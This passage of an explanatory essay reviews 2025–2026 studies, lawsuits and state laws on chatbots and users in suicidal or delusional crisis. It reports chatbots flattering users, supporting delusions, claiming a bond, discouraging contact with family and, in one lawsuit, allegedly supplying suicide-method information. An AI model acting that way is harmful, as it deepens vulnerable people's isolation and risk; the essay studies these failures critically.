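Two of their other findings are more clearly bad. People trained to help someone in a suicidal crisis learn to find out what is stopping that person from getting help, such as the cost or a bad experience in hospital. Chatbots asked about this in only 2 per cent of the replies that urged outside help. Also, the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending other people, the more often it presented itself as the user's support. That may comfort someone for an evening, but it leaves a person in danger relying on software that can't visit or call an ambulance.

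*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models met 88.4 per cent of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the middle-ranked model met 71.4 per cent. Models rarely wrote anything harmful. But in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a suitable service. Most of these replies still pointed to some human help.

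The clinicians' example replies scored 98.7 per cent, but a language model had drafted them from the list of criteria before the clinicians revised them, so the score doesn't show how well a clinician would do in a live conversation. Comparing the models with each other is more useful. On calming the user down, the best model met 74.6 per cent of the criteria and the middle one 46 per cent, so many companies could do better with existing technology.

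### Companion apps and long conversations

For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), Singapore's media regulator tested companion apps and general assistants as the public uses them. A language model simulated six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly person, in 960 conversations. Another model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as agreeing that things were hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general assistants.

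General assistants varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about as bad as the better companion characters. Even the two safest assistants produced at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations. One of the three Character.AI characters was designed as a bully, which probably made companions look worse than a typical friendly character would. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the human experts checked its definitions but not its verdicts. These limitations are reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they don't easily explain such a large gap between the best assistants and the companion apps.

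The hardest test uses conversations that really went wrong. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, collected chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave newer models the same conversations up to a certain message and had them write the next reply. The percentages of replies showing each kind of behaviour were:

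| Behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting delusions | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Flattery | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Claiming a bond with the user | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Helping with harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had deliberately chosen the worst stretches of each conversation, so a new attempt was likely to be less bad even though the model hadn't improved. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns, which still show a large improvement. Not every company has made such an improvement, since a recent Grok model supported delusions in about 70 per cent of its replies.

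Long conversations remain a weakness. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) likewise found that risk usually built up over several turns in simulated conversations with nine chatbots. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in August 2025, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards "so they remain reliable in long conversations". A test that scores only the first reply would miss this failure, and the people most attached to a chatbot are the most likely to have a long history with it.

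### What OpenAI's percentages mean

OpenAI published its estimate of possible psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's users in October 2025, along with two others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a typical week, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of emotional reliance, or about 1.2 million people in each group. The three groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

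The figure for emotional reliance is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI described emotional reliance as heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and attachment doesn't always harm the rest of someone's life.

The figure for suicidal users is also uncertain, because even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of users, or 800,000 people, are in danger, and that OpenAI's system detects 80 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 1.2 million people in total, nearly half of them false alarms. A system that raises few false alarms but misses many people could produce the same total. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, since many of the same people will appear week after week.

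Even if ChatGPT responded well to 99 per cent of 1.2 million people a week, it would still fail 12,000 of them, so the quality of its replies matters a great deal. The figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year.

OpenAI reported these estimates along with an update to its default model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI had already started sending some conversations showing acute distress to slower models that reason before they answer, and it planned to let users name a trusted contact, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. MORTON's users had a person nearby who could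 step in, and a trusted contact would partly restore that.

### Two lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the company had designed its characters in a way that drew him into an intense, sexualised relationship with one of them, and had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had business ties to the company.

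In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about design defects, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling was important for other families, but a judge at that point assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Liao and colleagues write that the BBC "documented" a boy whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, which presents an allegation as a finding.

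Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework aid and became his closest confidant, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite safety warnings. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

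Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write things in between that make a boy less likely to call it. Nepal's experiments show why counting referrals does little to resolve the dispute. Lawsuits have claimed that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, but Moore and colleagues still described these claims as allegations in August 2026. They are hard to prove because a court has to decide what would have happened to one person if the replies had been different, and no clinical trial or benchmark can show that.

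Some philosophers think nobody may be fully responsible in such cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies the "responsibility gap" to chatbots that give personal advice. Developers can't predict a particular reply, the model can't be held to account, and responsibility is spread among designers, companies, regulators and the user. This resembles Weizenbaum's complaint that no human answers for a machine's decisions.

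The Garcia ruling suggests that the gap is smaller in law than in philosophy. A court can find that a carmaker should have designed its brakes better without knowing why they failed on a particular morning. Similarly, a family could argue that a company knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations and released the product anyway. That argument concerns a decision people made, so it doesn't depend on explaining any particular sentence the model wrote.

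### What the law now requires

Lawsuits come after the harm. Since 2025 several American states have also set rules in advance:

| State | In force | Main duties | If a company breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks but must review any treatment plan | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York | November 2025 | Companions must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services; notice at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human | State penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
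| California | January 2026 | Companions must have a published procedure for suicidal users, including referral; notice that it is an AI if users could be misled; extra protection for children | People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Illinois has come closest to the ban Weizenbaum wanted, but for a different reason. Its law is meant to ensure that patients get therapy from qualified people, while he objected to machine therapy even if it worked. The law covers much less than he would have liked, since it exempts self-help materials and peer support. It would probably stop Colby from selling a conversational program as therapy, but not from building one to help a therapist with paperwork.

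New York and California mostly require what careful early builders did voluntarily. Their referral rules serve the same purpose as Barney's switch to a list of services. Their notices rely on the argument Colby made when accused of deception, and have the same weaknesses. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is closer to what Slack asked for, because it limits companies' ability to sell or share what users tell them.

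California defines a companion partly by whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, so the definition may include general assistants. But all 17 chatbots in Nepal's tests already handled the part of a crisis conversation that the referral duty covers. Neither state specifies what a chatbot should do when the user refuses the referral.

The FDA comes closer to the validation Lederberg called for, since it can require evidence that a chatbot is safe and effective, though usually only if the maker claims to treat an illness. In November 2025 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers how to judge such products, using the example of a prescription chatbot for adults diagnosed with depression by a doctor. At the time it had not authorised any mental-health device based on generative AI. The panel discussed how to monitor patients and when a human should step in, which Selmi's team had also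 had to decide.

The December 2025 draft of China's 2026 rules against emotional dependence would have gone further by requiring a person to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. That person could judge what to do and answer for it, as Weizenbaum thought somebody should. At ChatGPT's scale, such a rule would also be very expensive. If each of 1.2 million people a week needed half an hour of attention, a company would have to employ about 15,000 people full time, before allowing for false alarms.

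From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will show how many times a chatbot displayed a phone number, but not how many people called it or what happened to those who didn't.
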